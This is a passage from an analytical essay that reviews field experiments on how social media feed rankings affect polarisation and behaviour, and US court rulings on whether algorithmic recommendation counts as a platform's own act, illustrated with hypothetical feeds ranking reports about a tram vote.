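The most widely discussed null result comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds for three months. With more than 20,000 participants on each platform, they found no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes (*Science*, 2023).

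Newest-first feeds substantially changed what people saw. On both platforms, participants with these feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. They used both platforms less. The null result on attitudes is therefore not evidence that ranking has no effect on the information people get. The change in what people saw is the more relevant finding for anyone who thinks an operator can wrong a reader who has already voted by post.

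Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the null result in the 2020 experiment, which tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off for people who had already used it. Switching it off on X had no detectable political effect either, possibly because of the accounts people had already followed. If that explanation is right, Guess and colleagues' result doesn't show that the algorithm had no earlier effect. The explanation remains a hypothesis for Facebook and Instagram because nobody has published the matching experiment of switching their algorithms on.

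In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues questioned the 2020 experiment's use of the ranked feed as a control. They wrote in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. Readers of the original paper might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation better than newest-first order does. Guess and colleagues replied in the same journal and stood by their findings.

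The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds during those months, despite the emergency changes, because assignment was random. But it compared newest-first order with a version of Facebook's ranking that the company had adjusted for a crisis, so the result may not apply to the version people had in an ordinary month.

Other experiments have compared using a platform with leaving it. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced people's political polarisation. In another, leaving during the 2020 election reduced the net votes participants reported for Trump, although this result missed the significance threshold set in advance. These effects needn't conflict with the null results for newest-first feeds, because someone who leaves Facebook loses every post, including those from accounts they would have followed anyway.

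Experiments modelled on YouTube have found small effects too. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site with real videos and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Slanting the recommendations for some of them had little effect on their views about policy, but the exposure was short and the participants weren't using their own accounts. Milli and colleagues note that later studies of YouTube itself found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These studies count against the idea that recommendations push unwilling viewers towards extreme content. But a recommendation may have led to the subscription, just as the ranked feed on X may have led to a follow.

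### Moving hostile posts up and down

A more targeted experiment leaves most of a platform's ranking in place and changes the position of one type of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed. A language model was then used to check political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

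Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a week, it either moved hostile posts far down the feed or inserted more of them at random positions. Participants rated their warmth towards people in the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

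| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

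Piccardi and colleagues report that the effects on warmth are about as large as three years of the recent trend in the United States. Two of the four intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The effects on anger had disappeared by the follow-up survey.

The extension moved hostile posts down the feed without deleting them. Participants could still reach these posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In practice, a low rank worked almost like a filter. This weakens the defence that the missing tram reports are still available to anyone who looks for them.

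The experiments also give rough estimates of the effects of adding hostile posts to a feed and of burying them. The effects on warmth were similar in size and opposite in direction, but the changes in exposure were quite different. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, and about 10.6% of the feed was hostile before the changes began, or roughly 17 hostile posts a day. On those averages, the group whose feeds had hostile posts buried saw about 15 fewer a day, and the group whose feeds had them added saw about four more. The intervals are too wide to conclude that an added post matters more than a buried one, but the results give no sign that burying posts is harmless because it merely leaves something out.

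Few participants seem to have realised what the extension was doing. About 74% said it had made no difference to their experience on X, and others guessed changes that the researchers hadn't made. This helps an experiment, because people who know its purpose may adjust their answers. It also suggests that an operator could make the same changes without most users noticing.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

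A later project tested whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the desktop feeds of people using Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed 9,386 participants, who had either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Three of these came from a competition among researchers:

- One replaced political posts with posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
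- One replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- One added posts from 95 credible news organisations with different political leanings.

The other two moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. One of them also moved down insults and outrage.

Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of dislike between parties by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). This included a drop of about 1.5 points, on the same 100-point scale, in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. The effect is tiny, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the change for everybody, partly because they couldn't alter feeds on phones.

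Even the small effect is uncertain. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the ten were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be about 40%. But the direction of the effect matches what Piccardi and colleagues found. Considered separately, only two of the five rankings had a significant effect on polarisation: the one that moved insults and outrage down (−0.042) and the one that added news (−0.044). The other three had estimated effects in the same direction.

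The alternative rankings changed active time only slightly, reducing it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increasing it by 0.32 on X (p < 0.01). Bennett thought the moral question was how easily someone could have avoided a harm. By that standard, a company can't assume that every alternative to its current ranking would be expensive, and on X some might even increase revenue.

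Participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01). Most of this effect came from the two rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes. People may dislike reading things that contradict their views, or they may have preferred the posts that the new ones replaced.

Like the operator of Feed B, these researchers selected posts in order to change how readers felt about politics. They acknowledge that designing rankings to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Unlike Feed B's readers, the participants had agreed to take part in a study that altered their feeds. If the study seems acceptable and Feed B doesn't, the aim of influencing people can't be the only thing wrong with Feed B.

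### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

The companies' software kept learning during these experiments. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examined what happens when that software learns from a temporary change. The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users.

The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software raised the score of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of users:

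score = f(user, video, context) + b

Here b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform has not disclosed. It applied only until a reminder first appeared in the user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

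During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the bonus group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The reported standard errors imply confidence intervals of about 13.9 to 15.6% and 1.9 to 2.5%. These are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each person's eight days of use as separate observations. Both effects would still be clearly above zero even if those eight days counted as one observation.

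After the bonus campaign ended, total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the software adjusted its recommendations. In the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in the treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, the share of celebrity entertainment was 0.6% higher, and the share of current affairs was 1.3% lower. These are relative changes to small shares, so a typical user would hardly notice them.

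The researchers inferred this update from what the feeds contained because they couldn't observe the software adjusting itself. The videos may instead have worked as advertisements that changed people's tastes, with the recommender following that change. Luo and colleagues argue against this, partly because the effects lasted so long and spread to so many categories. But users also watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could reflect either better recommendations or a greater appetite for videos. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%, a surprisingly large effect for one video of less than 30 seconds.

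Whatever the mechanism, the campaign had the opposite effect to its stated aim. Judged only by the operator's intent, it would count as an attempt to help people sleep. The company also had an interest in learning from the experiment, and it earns money when people watch more, but nothing in the paper indicates that its staff expected this result.

The weeks after the campaign are harder to describe as an act or an omission. The staff had removed the bonus and were no longer promoting the reminders, yet people were still up later than they would have been. If the operator of Feed B apologised and replaced the rule with ordinary click ranking, the software's records would still contain months of clicks on favourable reports and none on unfavourable ones, so it might keep recommending the favourable reports. To restore the earlier feed, the operator would have to do something more, such as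 deleting those records or showing the unfavourable reports until the records showed how often people click on them.

### True posts and missing posts

Very little of this evidence looks at true posts separately from false ones. Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, Milli and colleagues by emotion and hostility, and Piccardi and colleagues by the attitudes they expressed. Posts in any of these categories can be true or false. When people's views changed, the cause might have been false claims, an unrepresentative selection of true ones, or the tone of the posts.

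The news-adding ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closest to a test with reliable items. It inserted posts from outlets that experts rated as factual, up to 15% of the feed. People's dislike of the other party fell slightly, but Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on their knowledge of the news. Accurate posts can apparently change how people feel about politics without increasing their knowledge enough for a survey to detect. However, this test did the opposite of Feed B, because it added a balanced set of sources to whatever people were already reading.

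Allen and colleagues' estimate for vaccine stories on Facebook was closer to Feed B's situation, but it couldn't isolate the effect of ranking. The field experiments do isolate that effect, but they don't control for truth.

A better test would start with a fixed pool of reports that fact-checkers had verified, such as the 40 about the tram. Using an extension like Piccardi and colleagues', researchers could show some people a random selection and others only favourable reports. They would then ask how confident people were in the tram and how many of the 40 reports they thought were favourable. The second question matters because a reader can judge the tram correctly and still misjudge how many reports were favourable. None of the experiments above used readers' estimates of what the feed left out as a main outcome.

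Such a test could also include people who learn that the operator picks only favourable reports. Enke's participants often failed to correct for a selection rule they knew, but people might have more reason to wonder what was left out when the subject is a local vote.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift on X, the test would need about 1,100 people in each group. For an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the average in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it would need about 21,500 in each group. A platform could recruit that many people in a morning, but an independent team would struggle to.

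## Court rulings on whether recommending is the platform's own act

Judges have had to classify ranking as an act or an omission because people who blame a feed for a death or an illness have sued the companies that run it. The leading cases concern violence and compulsive use, not readers who drew a wrong conclusion from accurate reports. But the lawyers, like the philosophers, argue about whether the company did something or only let something happen.

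US courts ask separately whether a platform did anything that makes it liable and whether a law shields it from the claim. For that shield, platforms rely on Section 230, a 1996 statute on online services, and the First Amendment, which protects speech against government restriction.

### Agnostic algorithms and "passive nonfeasance"

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. The family alleged that the companies let ISIS supporters post, recommended the posts to users likely to be interested, and removed too few of them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

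The Court took its test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case that held the partner who kept a burglar's accounts liable for a killing the burglar committed during a burglary. The test requires that the person who received help committed a wrong, that the helper was generally aware of playing a role in something unlawful, and that the helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The family met the first two requirements but not the third. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show little of one needs to show more of the other.

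Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, reasoned that the platforms were open to almost anyone and that their algorithms matched any content with any user likely to view it. The algorithms therefore appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and were part of the infrastructure that handled everything on the platform, with no special treatment for ISIS. The remaining complaint was that the companies had not done enough to remove ISIS, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. Liability for aiding by inaction requires a strong showing of both assistance and knowledge, and the family had not identified any duty to remove the posts. The Court held that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not have turned distant inaction into substantial assistance with this attack.

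The Court's inference from "agnostic" to "passive" is weak. Whether an algorithm treats all content alike is relevant to what its operator knew and wanted, but it doesn't show that the operator did nothing. A driver who fails to notice a pedestrian has still acted. The Court had good reason to consider knowledge, since the statute requires it, but it could have rejected the claim on that ground without deciding whether the conduct was active or passive.

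On this reasoning, the operators of Feeds C and D are passive because their rules do not depend on what a report says about the tram. The operator of Feed B is not passive, because it gave favourable reports special treatment. But B's readers could not rely on aiding and abetting either, because that doctrine requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and the journalists who wrote ten accurate reports committed none. A reader would have to complain about the operator's own conduct, which was not the claim in *Taamneh*.

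### Whether a running service keeps acting

Thomas wrote that once the platforms and algorithms were running, the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* objects that this treats providing a service as a single act at launch. Staff operate, maintain and update a platform, and it would eventually stop working if they did nothing. On this view, a company is acting for as long as it hosts a post, and stops only when it removes the post or cuts off the user.

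The post supports this with *Barber v. Superior Court*, a California case about doctors charged with murder for withdrawing a patient's life support. The appeals court held that ending the treatment was an omission. It reasoned that although the machines were partly "self-propelled", each pulse of the respirator was comparable to an injection given by hand, so switching the machine off was like not giving the next injection. By the same reasoning, each automatic ranking of a feed is something the company does.

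This is close to Foot's point that it makes no moral difference whether someone has to turn a respirator on every morning. It also resolves the puzzle from Bennett's test, in which an engineer made the outcome happen on launch day but allowed it from the next day on.

In *Barber*, continuing is the act and stopping is the omission, but in *Taamneh* continuing is the omission, so stopping would seem to be the act. The blog's example is protesters in an authoritarian state who use a platform to avoid arrest. If stopping is an act, a company that withdraws its service might be actively helping the police, and could avoid liability only by continuing to serve the protesters.

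However, the classification in *Barber* kept doctors from standing trial for murder after they had ended treatment that the court considered ineffective, so a judge who found their conduct acceptable had a reason to call it an omission. Cushman and colleagues found that ordinary people also tend to classify conduct this way when they find it acceptable. The comparison shows that automation needn't turn an act into an omission, but courts may still consider who deserves blame when they choose between the two labels.

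According to the blog, the companies would probably have won anyway, because they apparently knew nothing of the planned attack and their services had only a weak link to the shooting. It also describes a risk that in later cases a company could hand a task to software and then say it only watched. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the decision was limited to the allegations and the statute before the Court.

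### Section 230 and the split over recommendations

On the same day, the Court declined to decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 covers recommendations. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it in response to two rulings from New York that had made it safer for services not to moderate. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried without review. In 1995 another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed.

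Section 230 protects platforms even when they actively select, arrange or reject other people's posts, as publishers do. Courts disagree about whether recommending a post is another way of publishing it or a new statement by the platform.

The appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states took the broad view in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and their families, argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's posts to people who were receptive to them. Two of the three judges held that a publisher is still a publisher when it uses algorithms to match material with readers' interests. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed about suggestions of friends and groups. He thought that by making these suggestions, Facebook was itself telling users that they would be interested in the person or group.

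In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered at a church in Charleston argued that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised the killer. The appeals court for South Carolina and nearby states held that Section 230 barred her claims. According to Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*, the judges accepted that Facebook directs harmful content to receptive users to increase its profits. They treated this as editing that Facebook had automated, and left any change in the law to Congress.

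In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. It held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and that Section 230 covers only information from someone else. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You feed had shown her a video of it. The ruling let her mother's claims proceed. The judges added that the answer might be different if Nylah had found the video through a search, because TikTok would then look more like a repository of other people's videos than a promoter of them. They did not decide whether TikTok was liable for her death.

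The disagreement is partly about what harmed the person who is suing. In Anderson's case, the danger was in the video, which would have been just as dangerous if a friend had sent it to her. A judge can therefore say that the claim depends on what the video's maker provided, even if TikTok chose to show it. Feed B would be a better case for the reasoning in *Anderson*, because the operator alone created the false impression that the evidence is overwhelmingly favourable, by selecting which reports to show. None of the ten reports gives that impression by itself.

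The broad reading of Section 230 remains in force in much of the country. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that the statute barred a suit by Rohingya plaintiffs who said that content on Facebook had incited violence against their villages in Myanmar. Mealey's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026) reports that the court ruled this way because other people had written the content.

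### What *Moody* left open

The court in *Anderson* relied on the Supreme Court's decision a month earlier in *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), a free speech case that did not involve Section 230. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the services the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's. A platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include under its own content standards and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles. The laws could not override that choice merely to give users a different balance of views.

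In a footnote, the Court declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether such an algorithm, which shows people whatever it predicts they will like, expresses anything on the company's behalf.

That gap covers Feed C almost exactly. Feed B is on the protected side of it because its operator selects reports to promote a view about the tram. Large platforms usually combine the two kinds of rule. X's optional filters against gore and spam apply standards about content, while its weighted sum counts predicted reactions. The sum also reflects judgments, since somebody decided that a reply is worth ten likes and not 27, but these concern behaviour rather than what posts say.

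The *Anderson* judges could rely on *Moody* only if its footnote did not apply. They noted that TikTok's algorithm took account of age and other demographic details as well as what a user did online. This answer is weak because knowing a user's age may help predict what the user will watch, but it isn't a standard for which videos deserve to be seen.

### The mirror in *Meta v. Bonta*

California's SB 976 forbids platforms to give minors personalised "addictive" feeds unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, was the first to challenge it. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that the association could not bring this part of the case on its members' behalf, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The ruling let most of the law take effect, according to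 the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025).

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, and on 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules. MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google denied injunction against Calif. social-media addiction law* (2026) quotes his finding that the companies had not shown that their feeds "convey an expressive message or reflect human editorial judgment". According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, Davila compared the feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", because the algorithms suggest content based on each user's own activity, and contrasted them with the moral judgments in the companies' community guidelines. He also used the phrase "dumb pipes" from an opinion in *Moody* by Justice Samuel Alito, who had not joined the majority's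 account of feeds.

The mirror comparison fits some feeds better than others. If Feed C predicts clicks for each reader, a supporter of the tram sees some of their own preferences in it, but if it uses one prediction for the whole city, they see other people's. Both versions badly exaggerate differences in preference, because a click rate of 5.1% earns ten places and a rate of 5.0% earns none. A person whose interests were reported this way would not recognise them as their own, and the company chose the rule that exaggerates the gap.

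Davila, however, asked whether the ranking communicates something on the company's behalf, and a feed that mirrors its users inaccurately may communicate as little as one that mirrors them accurately. He did not hold that the companies do nothing to users. California's legislators passed the law because they think personalised feeds affect children, and a judge can accept that while finding no message in the feeds.

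EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California in the case, welcomed the ruling as a setback for overbroad free-speech claims. The companies appealed and, within a week, asked for an order blocking the rules while the Ninth Circuit considers the appeals, according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube ask judge to block California's addictive feed law* (2026). Davila also refused that request because he found no proof that complying in the meantime would irreparably harm the companies, MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported. These rulings were preliminary, and the companies could still win on appeal.

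### Suing over the design

Other plaintiffs avoid the argument about recommendations by suing over a product's design. They follow *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons used it and died in a car crash. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned a feature Snap had built, not anything a user had posted.

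The highest court in Massachusetts extended this approach to Instagram in *Commonwealth v. Meta* on 10 April 2026. The state alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children and had misled the public about its safety. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Massachusetts High Court* (2026) reproduces much of Justice Dalila Argaez Wendlandt's opinion for a unanimous court. In her reading, a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it has two elements:

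- a dissemination element, meaning that the claim makes the company liable for passing information to others
- a content element, meaning that the liability is based on what the information says.

The claim about compulsive use did not meet the content element of the immunity. It concerned features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and disappearing posts, which the state said would hold children's attention whatever the posts were about. Meta replied that these features couldn't addict anyone without posts to scroll through. Wendlandt answered that needing some content is different from causing harm through that content. The claim that Meta had misled the public also fell outside the immunity because the statements were Meta's own.

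Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the opinion for analysing the word "publisher" at length while ignoring the word "speaker" next to it in the statute. That is a real gap, but it may not have changed the result, because a complaint about autoplay hardly treats Meta as the speaker of the videos. The blog, which defends a broad reading of Section 230, also warns that little of the statute may be left in Massachusetts. However, the court ruled at an early stage of the case, took the state's allegations as true and did not consider the First Amendment.

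This test may not help readers of Feed B much, because their complaint that all ten reports favoured the tram depends on what the reports say. A Massachusetts court might well find that the complaint has the content element and dismiss it. Someone who couldn't stop scrolling through the same feed would have a better chance. The design cases therefore move the law towards the harm of holding people's attention and away from the harm of misleading them. However, Section 230 does not protect a platform's own wording. If the operator had put "All today's tram reports" above the ten, that heading would be the operator's own statement.

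Juries have begun to decide such claims. In the Los Angeles trial at which Zuckerberg testified, jurors found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. By late March 2026 there was more than one verdict against Meta, and Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned even the company's critics against celebrating. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out that verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. The same argument had failed in Massachusetts. It is also partly empirical, since one could test it by giving people the same posts with and without autoplay and endless scrolling.

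More trials are likely. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal before trial in cases that include one brought by California. Nguyen's opinion for the panel, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), held that the court had no jurisdiction to hear the appeals at that stage, because Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, strongly criticise this reasoning and argue that the section's main benefit was ending weak cases early. The California Attorney General noted in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) that the court also refused to delay a trial due to start that week.

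### *Patterson v. Meta*

The case that came closest to directly answering whether recommending is a platform's own act ended without an answer. In May 2022 Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued many companies, arguing that their platforms had addicted him and fed him the racist conspiracy theory he acted on. A trial judge let the claims proceed in 2024, but a state appeals court dismissed them by three votes to two in July 2025.

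Lindley (2025) wrote for that majority in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* that recommending someone's content does not make it the platform's own. The plaintiffs had tried to frame their case as one about product design, as in *Lemmon*. The judges replied that nobody could plausibly claim Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* (2025). A useful test is whether swapping the posts for harmless ones would remove the harm. If it would, the complaint is at least partly about content. This is also true of a complaint about Feed B, because ten reports about cats would not have misled anyone about a tram.

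New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026 by four votes to three. Across all three courts, seven judges voted to dismiss the whole case and six would have let at least part of it continue.

Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes an unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion that divides the defendants into two groups. The plaintiffs had argued that addictive features took the services outside Section 230. Their claims against Discord, Twitch, 4chan and Amazon failed because they never specified what those features were on these services. Goldman, who defends Section 230, reads this part of the opinion as upholding a dismissal under the statute.

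The majority ruled for Meta, Google, YouTube, Reddit and the rest on causation grounds. It held that the shooting was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed their platforms, and that Gendron's conduct was extraordinary enough to break the causal chain. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026) confirms that the majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected these companies. A footnote limits the decision to cases in which the features allegedly harmed one person, who then harmed the plaintiffs.

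Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote but agreed with much of the other side's case. She thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products, and that young users whose own mental health had suffered could probably make out a claim. But Gendron had planned his attack at length, and she knew of no court that had found provocative content to be the legal cause of someone's violent crime. She also worried that liability would have almost no limit if a correlation between using a platform and a harmful act were enough. She doubted that New York's existing Section 230 test, which protects a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", could settle whether what modern platforms do counts as one.

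In dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera, joined by Chief Judge Rowan Wilson and Judge Shirley Troutman, would have let the plaintiffs try to prove their claims against the main platforms, but did not find the companies liable. She wrote that no federal or state law required the court to "slam the courthouse door". The Associated Press' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports that her opinion cites Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose mental health had badly declined.

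John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, told the broadcaster BTPM News that on Halligan's reasoning the killer could sue for his addiction but the people he shot could not. That does follow, but the distinction has some basis in law. Judges often treat a person's deliberate crime as ending the responsibility of anyone further back in the chain, because the criminal could have chosen otherwise. Foot's account also depends on whose sequence of events it is. Elmore's objection is stronger if the addiction had weakened Gendron's ability to choose, which the plaintiffs hoped to prove.

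A resident who never opens the app but has to live with a tram line that Feed B's readers voted for is somewhat like the families, because the harm reached the resident through other people's decisions. But it is not extraordinary for people to vote for something after reading ten good reports about it, so under the majority's test the effect on the vote would be much easier to foresee than a massacre. A reader who complains about their own false impression doesn't face this difficulty, because that harm doesn't depend on anyone else's decision.

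Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had supported dismissal, told BTPM News that the court had not resolved whether services can be liable in New York for how they rank other people's speech. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) is about a brief in the case that opposed excluding all recommendations from Section 230 protection.

### Claiming the feed and disowning it

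Critics accuse platforms of inconsistency for calling feeds their own expression when a state regulates them, then describing the content as other people's and the algorithm as neutral when a victim sues. The 2025 majority in *Patterson* accepted that the First Amendment and Section 230 together gave the companies a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position, but saw no contradiction in this. It wrote that both laws protected the companies and that at least one would always protect them.

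Courts ask different questions under the First Amendment and Section 230. Under the First Amendment, they ask whether the government is interfering with expression, while under Section 230 they ask whether a claim treats the service as the publisher of information that came from someone else. The answer to both can be yes. For example, an editor who chooses ten poems out of 40 for an anthology expresses a view about poetry, even though other people wrote every line. Section 230 protects publishing, so a company that relies on it is not claiming to be passive.

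This answers most of the charge as it concerns Section 230. It also exposes a weakness in *Anderson*. The judges reasoned that because selecting a video is expressive, the video no longer counted as someone else's, but an editor who selects poems for an anthology doesn't become their author. The reply still leaves a claim like Feed B's outside the immunity, because that claim is about the selection, which is the editor's own work.

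The charge of inconsistency is stronger against the argument that won *Taamneh*. A company can't consistently describe one ranking rule as indifferent to content when a victim sues and as an editorial judgment about content when a state regulates it. But it can apply the two descriptions to different parts of its system. X could describe its filters as editorial and its click predictions as indifferent to content, but it would then have to accept that the First Amendment may protect only the filters. Davila drew roughly that line between the companies' guidelines and their personalised feeds.

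Courts have also begun to rule against platforms whether or not they consider a feed to be the platform's own speech. TikTok lost in *Anderson* because the judges considered its feed to be its own speech, and it lost before Davila because he did not. In August 2026, a day after Davila denied the companies' First Amendment claim, a New Mexico court found that Section 230 does not protect Meta's algorithms and engagement features, according to Mondaq's account of the California order. These were separate cases about different rules, and higher courts may reverse either ruling. But they make it hard to maintain that either Section 230 or the First Amendment must always protect a platform. They also suggest that the companies aren't alone in being inconsistent, since judges have now treated the same kind of feed both as the platform's own speech and as a conduit for other people's.

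### The tram feeds in court

The table applies each line of reasoning to a case in which a reader forms a false impression of the 40 reports. No court has ruled on such a case, so the entries are inferences.

| Reasoning | Feed B | Feed C | Feed D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh*: a content-agnostic algorithm is passive | Active | Passive | Passive |
| *Force* and *M.P.*: arranging others' content is publishing | Probably immune | Probably immune | Probably immune |
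| *Anderson*: an expressive selection is the platform's own speech | Not immune | Not immune if the ranking counts as expressive | Doubtful, since sorting by time expresses little |
| *Commonwealth v. Meta*: immunity covers claims based on content | Probably immune | Probably immune | Probably immune |
| *Moody* and *Meta v. Bonta*: free speech protects editorial judgment, perhaps not a mirror | Protected | Perhaps not protected | Perhaps not protected |

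The bottom row conflicts with the moral judgment many people would make. The operator of Feed B, who set out to sway a vote, has the strongest free speech claim, because opinionated newspapers also publish one-sided selections with a purpose. The operator of Feed C, who wanted only clicks, has a weaker claim. The First Amendment restrains governments because officials who could punish slanted selections would soon punish the ones they disliked. That is a good reason to protect Feed B from the state, but the operator can't use it to answer a reader who feels wronged by the feed.

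Losing immunity would not by itself make the operator of Feed B liable. A reader would still have to show a recognised legal wrong, and true reports about a tram are not defamatory. Most people's complaint about Feed B may not currently be grounds for a lawsuit in the US, and neither are many ordinary wrongs, such as breaking a promise to a friend.

Immunity also doesn't imply that ranking is an omission. *Force* and *M.P.* protect platforms because platforms select and arrange content, so a company that wins under those decisions has been found to be acting. Of the rulings here, only *Taamneh* rests on inaction, and it concerned one statute and a distant attack. Most of the platforms' court victories are therefore not evidence that ranking merely fails to show people things.

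Legislators and courts can change the moral position in one respect, by creating duties. The family in *Taamneh* lost partly because it could not identify a duty that the platforms had breached. If the operators of C and D had a duty like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, their conduct could count as a failure to meet it.

Trials can also produce evidence that a feed's readers could not get. Several philosophical tests depend on what an operator wanted, what staff knew and whether they would have minded a different result. Readers cannot learn this from the screen, where Feeds B, C and D look identical. Zuckerberg's emails about time spent became public because a lawyer could show them to a jury. An email telling an engineer to keep the report on rising costs out of the feed would help distinguish B from C more than anything in the ten reports.

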